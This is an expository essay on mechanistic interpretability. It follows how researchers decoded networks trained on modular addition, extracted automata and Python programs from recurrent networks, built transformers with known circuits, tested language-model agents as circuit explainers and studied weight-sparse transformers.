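For each frequency k, the number a sits on a circle at the angle 2πka/p. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so a sum and its remainder after division by p have the same position on the circle.

Write w for 2πk/p. The embeddings supply the cosine and sine of wa and wb. Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

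cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

A third compares the combined angle with the angle of a possible answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the input, so they can be fixed weights, and the last step is a weighted sum. The score for c therefore contains cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p). A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. Since p is prime, this happens for only one c, the remainder when a + b is divided by p.

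For example, if p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the sum is 9 and the remainder is 2. The table shows the score that each frequency gives to each answer.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
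| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer, 2, scores 1, and its neighbours, 1 and 3, each score 0.62. The other frequencies put the numbers around the circle in a different order, so the runners-up change each time. The three scores add up to 3 for the right answer and −0.5 for every other answer.

The gap is this clean because 1, 2 and 3 are all the possible frequencies for p = 7. For p = 113, a gap this clean would take all 56 frequencies, but the network's five work well enough. If they had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6. With a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, so a little noise could reverse their order.

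### Testing the account

Finding waves in a network doesn't prove that the network uses them to add. The chip's transistors also had rhythms, which were little help in working out what it computed. Nanda and colleagues therefore checked each step.

They first looked at the weights that convert the neurons' outputs into scores. Ten patterns, the cosine and sine of wc for the five frequencies, reproduced these weights with an error under 0.55%. Each pattern picks out one weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, which should follow cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) if the network uses the algorithm. The predicted wave explained 93% to 98% of the variance in each sum. The formula for the final scores, with one adjustable weight for each frequency, explained 95% of the variance across all 113 × 113 × 113 scores.

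The ablations were more convincing. Nanda and colleagues measured the network's loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives the right answer a lower probability. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, but removing any other frequency did not. Removing nearly everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten patterns from the neurons' outputs, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

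The simplified network works better than the original, which suggests that much of what the formula leaves out is noise. The microprocessor analysis would not have passed a test like this, because nobody could have replaced the chip with the six extracted signals and still run *Space Invaders*. Part of the transformer remained unexplained, however, since a formula based on a single frequency fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well but not the other 79.

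To find out when the adding circuit formed, Nanda and colleagues measured how well saved copies of the network from earlier in training performed with only the five frequencies, and how well without them. The circuit had formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on new pairs stayed poor. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers, so someone with only the test scores would have dated the circuit's formation too late.

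### The pizza algorithm

The identities require the network to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb), but its neurons only add their inputs and cut off negative totals. Attention can multiply, because it scales one symbol's embedding by a weight that depends on another symbol. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed this option from a network with p = 59 by fixing the attention weights, so that the layer only added the two embeddings. The network still learned to add. They called its method the pizza algorithm and Nanda's the clock.

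In the pizza algorithm, the network places a and b on a circle and takes the midpoint of the straight line between them. For p = 7 and k = 1, four unordered pairs have the answer 2. Their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre, with some on each side of the centre.

| Pair | Distance of midpoint from centre | Side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | first |
| 4 and 5 | 0.90 | second |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | first |
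| 3 and 6 | 0.22 | second |

Each answer has its own line, and the region nearest to a line forms two opposite slices of a pizza. The network has to determine which pair of slices contains the midpoint. It doesn't need to multiply for this, because taking absolute values makes the two sides equivalent, and two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value between them. The score for c becomes

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)),

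which is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre.

This extra factor is a weakness. When a and b are nearly opposite each other, as 3 and 6 are, their midpoint is close to the centre and all the scores are small. Using several frequencies helps because the pair is not nearly opposite on the other circles. For 3 and 6, the factor is 0.22 when k = 1 but 0.90 when k = 2.

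Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. When they reduced the embeddings to one circle at a time, the network with fixed attention failed at particular differences between a and b, whereas the accuracy of a network with ordinary attention didn't depend on the difference. For the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula only 75%. They also trained networks with mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention, and the algorithm changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention increased.

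But the tests can mislead when they are run on the whole network. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network with fixed attention, which should have used the pizza algorithm. The clock formula fitted its scores better, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86 for the pizza formula. Most of the network's neurons carried a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave raises the right answer's score most when a and b are opposite, where the pizza algorithm is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had seen the extra circles but thought they hardly affected the predictions. So clock-like scores don't show that a network adds angles the way the clock algorithm does.

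### Two algorithms or one

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, a whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. Of these, only 14 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5.

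A prime such as 7 has no smaller factors to divide by, but frequencies can narrow down the answer in a similar way, as the table for 5 + 4 shows. The answers with positive scores are 1, 2 and 3 for k = 1; 2, 5 and 6 for k = 2; and 0, 2 and 4 for k = 3. Only 2 is in all three groups. McCracken and colleagues call such groups approximate cosets, because their members are close together on a circle instead of sharing an exact remainder. They proved that neurons with a single wave for each input respond to groups like these, and found such neurons in the first layer of clocks, pizzas and networks with no attention layer.

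Their account also explains why a few frequencies are enough. Suppose a network uses m random frequencies with equal weight. The right answer scores m, and with probability at least ρ it beats every other answer by more than δm if

m > [2·ln n − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1],

where n is the number of possible answers. For n = 113, four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead of more than a tenth of the top score. For a hundred times as many answers, eight are enough. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on a wide range of n and found that the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. They couldn't explain why a network with one layer of neurons learns about n/2 frequencies when it has no trainable embedding, and only a handful when it has one.

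Whether this makes the clock and the pizza one algorithm depends on how much detail an algorithm includes. McCracken and colleagues fairly point out that programmers can implement the same search procedure with different data structures. But the shared description in terms of overlapping groups doesn't predict a difference that someone repairing a network would want to know about. If you cut the network down to one circle, a pizza fails on opposite pairs and a clock doesn't.

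Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and dispute that trained networks contain clocks at all. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong's team and examined the total input to each neuron before ReLU. A clock's attention layer should already have combined the angles, so the inputs to the neurons of one frequency should trace the edge of a circle. But in both networks the inputs filled a disc, as they would if attention had only added the embeddings. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

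If they are right, Nanda and colleagues described the scores correctly but were wrong about where the multiplication happens. This seems plausible, since Yip and colleagues had already found a network that produced clock-like scores without multiplying in its attention layer. The pizza and clock networks still differ, though. Zhong and colleagues also measured how the scores respond to small changes in each embedding, and the responses to a and b were almost identical in their pizza network but quite different in their clock network.

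Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trace the disc to the shifts of the waves. Suppose a neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, and shifts both by the same angle φ. Its input is then

cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ) = 2·cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2+φ).

The first cosine on the right doesn't contain φ, so every such neuron responds weakly to opposite pairs. If the two shifts differ from neuron to neuron, different neurons respond weakly to different pairs, so no pair gets a weak response from all of them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that with independent random shifts and matching output weights, the chance that the network adds correctly approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The proof doesn't show that training produces such weights.

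Researchers are still studying the task in 2026, and some of them now focus on how the waves arise. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) argues that each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and that the starting values determine which one comes to dominate. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) measures how much of the variation in the neurons' activity depends only on a + b, which doesn't require guessing which frequencies matter. Some evidence also suggests that the result applies beyond networks trained only to add. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a neuron with the predicted wave pattern, at frequency 11, in a model trained on a task that combines addition with assigning values to variables.

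### Turning an explanation into a proof

Even when an explanation accounts for a high percentage of the variance, it is unclear how much of the network's success it explains. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed the stricter test of using the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

The proof combines a program that reads the network's weights and returns a number with a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The explanation helps by showing which inputs the program can treat together. Where the explanation doesn't cover something, the program assumes the worst case, so a wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

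Gross and colleagues tried this on a simpler task than modular addition. They trained 151 transformers with attention but no layer of neurons to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copy what they attend to. There are 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
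|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers, and ignore most of their order | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation to group inputs further | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second method takes about four million times less computation than the first. It is valid because attention mixes its inputs in such a way that a network that is right on certain simpler inputs must also be right on the more complicated ones made from the same numbers. The third method uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number, which lets the program treat all sufficiently small numbers as one case.

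Running every input through the network requires no understanding of it, much like the giant table that Gurushankar and Grover excluded by limiting program length. A shorter proof has to use some regularity in the network, so its length and its guarantee together give a rough measure of how much someone has understood. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof methods and found that the shorter ones generally left fewer of the network's properties unexplained. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

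But a guarantee can be weak either because the explanation is wrong or because the explanation is right about everything important and the proof overestimates the remaining error. A hundred independent errors of size 0.1 typically add up to about 1, but a proof that doesn't exclude the case where they all point the same way can only guarantee a total of at most 10. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified four of the network's weight matrices separately. The actual combined error was small, but the worst case was so large that the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, some networks that people understand well will never have short proofs with good guarantees.

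Yip and colleagues applied the method to modular addition, which exposed a gap in the earlier work. Nanda's and Zhong's teams had shown what went into the layer of neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. They had checked that step by running all the inputs, which doesn't count as an explanation by Gross's standard.

The answer that Yip and colleagues found is a sum that approximates an integral. In a pizza network, the neurons with a given frequency have shifts φ spread fairly evenly around the circle. A neuron with shift φ outputs roughly ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)], multiplied by the distance factor from the pizza formula. It then contributes to the score for c with a weight proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). Adding up many such neurons is like adding the areas of narrow rectangles under a curve, and the exact area is

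∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(w(a+b−c)),

with φ running over a full turn. No single neuron multiplies cos(wa) by cos(wb), but together they produce the result that the multiplication would have given.

With this formula, Yip and colleagues could bound the error for all inputs at once from the neurons' shifts and weights. The computation required grows with the number of neurons plus p, instead of the number of neurons times p². For the four frequencies in their main network, the proof guaranteed errors of at most 48% to 70% of the integral's typical size, while the actual errors were only 3% to 5%. The bound is loose because it assumes the rectangles' errors all add up, when rectangles that are too large partly cancel those that are too small. Yip and colleagues also trained 150 more networks, and the pattern appeared in most of them.

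 The guarantee would be of little use to an engineer, but the search for it led Yip and colleagues to the integral.

A failed proof can also show where an explanation is wrong. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended Nanda's account from modular addition to other mathematical groups, such as the ways of reordering a list, and later work proposed a different mechanism for some of them. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that both accounts left out much of the networks' internal structure. It gave a fuller explanation and used it to prove good guarantees for a large fraction of the networks. For many of the others, the proof failed because the explanation didn't fit the network.

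### What people did and what computers did

People decided what to calculate, and computers trained the networks, calculated the Fourier transforms, fitted the waves and ran the ablations. Nanda and colleagues credited Tom Lieberum with noticing the periodic patterns inside the network and Neel Nanda with working out the algorithm from the weights. They wrote that the analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort".

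The decisive step was probably choosing the Fourier transform. It is easy to compute, but someone has to suspect that waves describe numbers on a clock face better than their size does. It helped that everyone knew the network was doing modular addition, for which mathematicians had long had the right tools.

In the later work, too, Zhong and colleagues devised measurements that let a computer sort trained networks into clocks and pizzas, but only after people had described both. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings under their strict criterion. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis. Compact proofs have the same limitation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a way to evaluate explanations that researchers have obtained by other methods. Automatically extracting a program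 from a trained network would let the computer do more of the discovery.

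## Turning small recurrent networks into programs

Researchers have tried since the 1990s to extract finite-state machines automatically from recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time. At each step, a recurrent network calculates a new list of numbers, called its hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the next symbol, then calculates its output from the new hidden state. A finite-state machine works the same way, but it has a fixed, finite set of states, while a hidden state of 100 decimal numbers can take far more values than anyone could list. If the network has learned a simple rule, though, many of these values will have the same effect on all later outputs, and grouping them should reveal a small machine.

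In 1996 Omlin and Giles divided the range of each hidden number into equal intervals and treated each combination of intervals as one state. Their networks had eight hidden numbers, so two intervals each would give at most 256 states. With 50 hidden numbers, the maximum would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Other researchers collected the hidden states from many inputs, grouped nearby ones into clusters, and recorded which cluster each symbol led to.

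Sometimes the same symbol leads from one cluster to two different ones. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) describes the usual remedy of keeping the more frequent transition. This always produces a machine, but it discards evidence that the cluster may contain two states that should be separate. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) points out that these methods fix the grouping before extraction starts and cannot correct one that is too coarse.

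### Learning a machine by asking questions

Weiss's team based their method on L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a finite-state machine from the answers to two kinds of question. A membership question is what the machine outputs after a given string of symbols. An equivalence question is whether a proposed machine is correct, and if it isn't, the answer must include a counterexample, a string on which the proposal gives the wrong output. The answers to equivalence questions make it possible to rule out every machine that behaves differently from the correct one, which Moore's experimenter could not do.

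Suppose a network outputs 1 when it has read an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. L* starts with the empty string and appends each symbol to it.

| String | Output | What L* concludes |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | This is the first state |
| 0 | 0 | A 0 leads back to the first state |
| 1 | 1 | A 1 leads to a second state |
| 10 | 1 | From the second state, a 0 leads back to it |
| 11 | 0 | From the second state, a 1 leads to the first |

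Every symbol now leads from each state to a known state, so L* proposes a two-state machine in which a 1 switches between the states and a 0 changes nothing. An equivalence question confirms this machine, so L* has learned a rule for strings of any length from five short strings and one confirmation.

Counterexamples matter when different states give the same output. Suppose the network outputs 1 only when the number of 1s leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 3. The empty string and the strings 0 and 1 all give the output 0, so L* first proposes a machine with a single state that always outputs 0. The counterexample 11 shows that the empty string and the string 1 can't lead to the same state, because adding another 1 gives 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. L* then also tests every string with another 1 added, and finds all three states.

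You can answer a membership question about a neural network by running it, but nobody can generally answer an equivalence question, because that would mean comparing the outputs for every possible string. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by comparing L*'s machine with a second guess about the network, made by grouping its hidden states as in the 1990s methods. All the hidden states start in one group. A program steps through the two guesses together until they disagree, then runs the network on the strings in question. If L*'s machine is wrong, the program has found a counterexample. If the grouping is wrong, the program splits a group and starts again, so the grouping becomes finer only when a real input requires it. The program stops when the two guesses agree, although both could still be wrong about the network. At least once, it accepted a two-state machine that matched its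 network badly.

The method usually worked well on simple rules. Weiss and colleagues trained a network on each of seven standard test rules for strings of 0s and 1s, such as "never three 0s in a row", and extracted the right machine from every network in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated machines, and 36 of the extractions produced exactly the right rule within the 30-second limit. On some of the harder networks they also tried dividing each hidden number into two intervals, but this didn't finish in 1,000 seconds and often left machines with over 60,000 states.

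The counterexamples also exposed networks that had learned the wrong rule. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the program found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But the extraction never produced a usable machine for this network. The last machine it proposed had 134 states and was hardly better than guessing, so Weiss and colleagues knew that the network was wrong but not what rule it had learned.

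A network trained to recognise balanced brackets showed another limit. Brackets can be nested to any depth, so no finite-state machine can check them all. Each machine that L* proposed was right up to a certain depth, and each counterexample taught it one more level. A person who saw this series would soon say "the brackets must balance", but L* could only make its table larger. (Near the end, the program found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, so the network hadn't quite learned the rule either.)

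L* uses the network's hidden states only to help search for counterexamples, and otherwise treats the network as one of Moore's sealed boxes. Its results therefore have the same limit as Moore's and do not show how the network stores its state.

### From hidden states to Python

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) turned recurrent networks into short Python programs by reading the networks' hidden states. Their method, MIPS, needs only examples of a task's inputs and outputs, and no person has to inspect the network.

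MIPS begins by searching for the smallest network that can learn the task. Each network has two parts, one that updates the hidden state and one that calculates the output. Five numbers describe its size: the length of the hidden state, and the width and depth of each part. That gives about 75 million designs, which MIPS ranks by simplicity, with shallow networks first. It tries larger and larger designs, training five copies of each from different random weights, until one copy gets every test example right. Then it searches back towards simpler designs for one that also succeeds.

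The size of the smallest successful network can be informative on its own. When the task was to output the number from k steps ago, that network had k + 1 hidden numbers, which is how many inputs it had to remember. For 16 of the tasks, one hidden number was enough.

The weights of even the smallest network usually look random. For example, one network might store a running total, while another stores three times the total and divides by three before the output. The two behave identically. With several hidden numbers there are many more possibilities, because a network can store mixtures of the quantities it needs. If h is the hidden state and x the input, and the update is linear, it has the form

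new h = Wh + Vx + b,

and the output depends on Uh. For any invertible matrix A, you can replace W by AWA⁻¹, V by AV, b by Ab and U by UA⁻¹, and no output will change. The random starting weights decide which version the training produces. This is a kind of degeneracy, but an easier kind than the crab's, because the mathematics specifies exactly which changes make no difference. MIPS can therefore convert a network to a standard version, in which the hidden numbers affect one another as little as possible, and round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

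Michaud and colleagues illustrate this step with the task of adding up the last five inputs. MIPS produced a correct program both with and without the step, but only the one produced with it is useful to a reader. Without the step, the program had five variables that started at values such as 198 and 483, and one of its update rules was b − c − d − e + x + 480. With it, the program stored the last five inputs in a row, moved each along one place when a new input arrived, and added them up.

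Next, MIPS looks for bits or whole numbers in the hidden states. For the addition of two binary numbers, it collected about 10,000 hidden states, which formed four tight clusters. The clusters correspond to the four combinations of two bits, the digit to write down and the digit to carry. The hand-built adder, treated as a Moore machine, has the same four states.

For tasks with whole numbers, the hidden states lie on a stretched and shifted grid, often with gaps. Suppose a hidden number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the differences are multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2, and MIPS can treat them as 1, 2, 4 and 5.

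The network is now a set of lookup tables, and the last step is to find a short formula for each. When a table contains only bits, MIPS can always list the combinations that give 1, in the style of McCulloch and Pitts. If the order of the inputs makes no difference, it also tries a formula based on how many of them are 1. It then keeps the shortest formula that fits. For binary addition, the result was

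new a = b XOR c XOR d

new b = (b + c + d > 1)

where c and d are the next two input digits, a is the output and b is the carry. These are the rules for units S and B in the hand-built adder. Michaud and colleagues also used a program-checking tool called Dafny to prove that the extracted program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones that the network never saw.

MIPS can find short rules like "at least ten of twenty" because its designers included counting among the forms to try. Its choice of labels also depends on those forms. Four clusters can receive two-bit labels in 24 ways, and MIPS picks the labels that give the shortest program. If b = 1 meant "nothing to carry", the carry rule could be c + d ≤ b, which is just as short as the usual one. MIPS wouldn't consider this formula, because swapping b with c changes the result. Even if it did, the usual labels would give a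 slightly shorter program, because the alternative labels would add a negation to the rule for a.

A reader still has to recognise b as a carry, which is easy here and could be hard for an unfamiliar algorithm.

### Half the benchmark

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, and it produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of them. Some of the tasks it failed were closely related to ones it solved.

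| Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|
| Adding binary numbers | Adding numbers in base 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 |
| Whether the last 3 bits contain an odd number of 1s | The same for the last 4 bits |
| Running total modulo 3 | Running total modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 |
| Sum of the last 2 to 7 numbers | Largest or smallest number so far |

The number of ways to label the clusters may explain the second row. A machine that tracks the last four bits needs 16 states, and 16 clusters can receive four-bit labels in about 21 trillion ways, compared with 40,320 for eight clusters.

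Michaud and colleagues identify two main reasons for failure. The first is noise, which can slightly blur the network's clusters and make a few entries in the lookup table wrong, as happened in a task about the difference between two absolute values. A person can still see the rule in such a table, but MIPS needs a formula that fits every entry. The second is that some networks don't use separate states. When the task was to say which digit had occurred most often so far, the networks stored information in continuous quantities, which MIPS can't decode because it looks for bits or whole numbers.

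The success rate of about half also depends on the benchmark's tasks. Michaud and colleagues removed every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, since they wanted to test extraction, not training. That is reasonable, but it left only tasks that were likely to have a clean answer.

A bigger reservation is that MIPS trains many networks and decodes only the smallest one that works. A neuroscientist studying a crab can't swap its neural circuit for a simpler one, nor can an engineer who needs to know what a particular network has learned substitute a smaller one that does the same job. Weiss and colleagues worked with whatever network they had, with up to 500 hidden numbers per layer. MIPS is good evidence that the smallest network for a simple task is often readable, but much weaker evidence about networks that weren't selected for simplicity.

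Michaud and colleagues also compared MIPS with GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest language model. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison is now dated, and only MIPS was decoding networks, because GPT-4 Turbo was given just example inputs and outputs. Newer tests give language models the network itself and use networks whose correct explanation is known.

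### Networks with an answer key

Anyone can check a program for binary addition, but nobody knows the correct program for most trained networks. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by starting with the program. Their compiler, also called Tracr, turns a program written in the language RASP into the weights of a transformer. RASP's operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One kind changes the value at each position of the input separately, as a layer of neurons does. For each position, the other kind selects a set of positions and averages their values, as attention does.

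Tracr turns programs into transformers. One example program calculates the fraction of symbols so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the first operation marks each x, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. The second averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr works out which values each operation can produce, turns the first into a layer of neurons and the second into an attention head, arranges these in order, and fills in the weights. The finished transformer stores 14 numbers for each symbol, of which 12 describe the input and the other two are the mark and the fraction. Researchers can then apply an interpretability method to the weights and compare its explanation with the original program.

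These transformers are much tidier than trained ones, because most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own place. A method could do well on them and fail on more realistic models. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to have the same circuits as the compiled ones.

The training uses interchange interventions. You run the transformer on one input, but replace one component's activity with the activity it would have had on another input. You make the corresponding swap in the known program, and adjust the transformer's weights until the two outputs agree. Components outside the intended circuit can still influence the answer after this training, so Gupta and colleagues also swapped those components' activity and trained the transformer to keep its output unchanged. The resulting weights looked much more like those of ordinary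 trained networks.

The collection has 86 transformers, and Gupta and colleagues used some of them to compare methods for finding circuits. One method, ACDC, clearly did better than one that removes whole components, which earlier tests on networks with unknown circuits had left uncertain. But like lesion studies, these methods only find which components matter, and someone still has to work out what each one does. The transformers may also be easier to explain than natural ones, since training forced each step of the program into a particular component.

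*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) reverses Tracr's process by extracting programs from trained transformers. The method is probably the closest successor to MIPS, and it doesn't search for the smallest network. It first rewrites the transformer as a program in a dialect of RASP, with a variable for each path information can take through the layers. The rewriting is exact if a rescaling step in each layer is close to linear, but the program is very large. With four attention heads per layer, the two starting variables become 11 after one layer and 56 after two.

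They then cut every part whose removal makes little difference and replace learned tables with simple standard operations where they can. They count the result as faithful if all its predictions match the transformer's on at least 90% of inputs.

This method often produced short programs for small transformers whose learned rules also worked on inputs longer than those in training. One of these programs finds the most common symbol by counting, and another keeps track of open brackets. The method didn't work for transformers that failed on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that these transformers contain no simple program. That may be right, but the assumption about rescaling also tends to hold better in transformers that handle longer inputs, so some of the failures could come from the method.

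*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) partially explains larger language models by replacing some of their attention heads with short programs. It reports that programs could replace up to 30–40% of a model's heads without reducing its performance on question-answering tests. Each program predicts only where its head attends, so the programs still fall far short of describing what the whole model computes.

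### Language models as decoders

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can explain a circuit, using 84 of the InterpBench transformers. Its system, HyVE, receives five example inputs and outputs and a list of the circuit's components. For each component, the language model writes code to examine its activity, proposes what it does, and then tests the proposal by intervening on the component. If the test refutes the proposal, the model tries again. Finally, it sorts the components into five categories, describes each one, and describes what the whole circuit does.

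| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components in the right category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks correctly identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The scores in the first and third rows are less impressive than they look. Of the 163 components, 72 belong to one category, so always choosing that category would score 44%. A language model can also often guess a task from the five examples alone, as GPT-4 Turbo had to. The descriptions of single components are a better test of decoding, and on these even the best model averaged only slightly above "partially correct".

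The three stronger models usually proposed a hypothesis that fitted their observations. Most of their failures came later, when they planned an incomplete test, wrote code that crashed, or ran out of ideas. This weakness differs from the one Jonas and Kording described, in which data were plentiful but nobody had a hypothesis.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of the ten components, but other researchers had already published an analysis of this circuit, so Claude may have learned part of the answer in training. The small transformers with compiled programs largely avoid this problem.

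It is still unclear how much these agents gain from looking inside a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that current tools for reading a network's internal activity gave agents no clear advantage. Agents can also investigate a model just by giving it inputs and studying its behaviour, as Moore's experimenter did.

### Training networks to be readable

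In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the networks easier to decode. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest transformers, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each and, for each task, removed as much of the transformer as they could while it still did the task well. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense transformers that predicted code equally well.

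One task was to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the position where the transformer has to choose the closing mark.

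A second circuit determines whether a list in the code should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realized that such a circuit should fail on long lists. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 symbols average 0.2, which is above the threshold, but among 40 symbols they average only 0.05. The transformer made this mistake on long nested lists, and so did dense transformers of similar ability. An extra opening bracket in a comment before the list could also make it close a simple list twice. Predicting a failure that nobody had seen is much stronger evidence for an explanation than fitting the data that suggested it.

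Each of the circuits the researchers explained fully by hand took one person about a day, and they had picked circuits that looked simple. Sparse transformers also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. Like MIPS, the method mostly explains networks that its designers made for the purpose.

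They did try to connect sparse and dense transformers. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse transformer together with a set of translations between its activity and that of an existing dense one. When they changed the sparse transformer's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense one, it became much more likely to choose the other mark.

Sparse networks may also suit automatic methods. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the surviving weights can be explained individually, unlike in dense models. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) includes neurons from sparse transformers in a test of agents that propose competing explanations and check them with specially written inputs. The agents'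 explanations were better than a language model's first attempts.

### A puzzle with every weight on view

Several groups have published networks as puzzles, as Hopfield and Brody did with their mouse. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges EIS VII* is a first-hand account by people who worked out the hidden rules behind two trained networks. In April 2026, Bau Lab released two small transformers and invited the public to find their algorithms. The trading firm Jane Street published a stranger network. The firm's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes the puzzle and how a student named Alex solved it.

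The network accepted text and output 0 for almost everything. Solvers had all its weights, in some 2,500 layers. Alex saw at once that the weights were whole numbers, so a person must have designed them. He decoded the last two layers by hand. They compare 16 numbers, each a byte, with 16 fixed values. For a number v and its target x, the layers calculate

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1),

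which is 1 if v equals x and 0 for any other whole number. The output is 1 only if all 16 match.

This approach didn't work on the rest of the network. Alex wrote a program to merge neurons that only copied a value or duplicated another neuron, which cut about 2 million nodes to 75,000. He gave the result to software that searches for inputs satisfying a set of logical conditions. After a day, the software had reduced the problem from 200,000 variables to 20,000, but it made no further progress.

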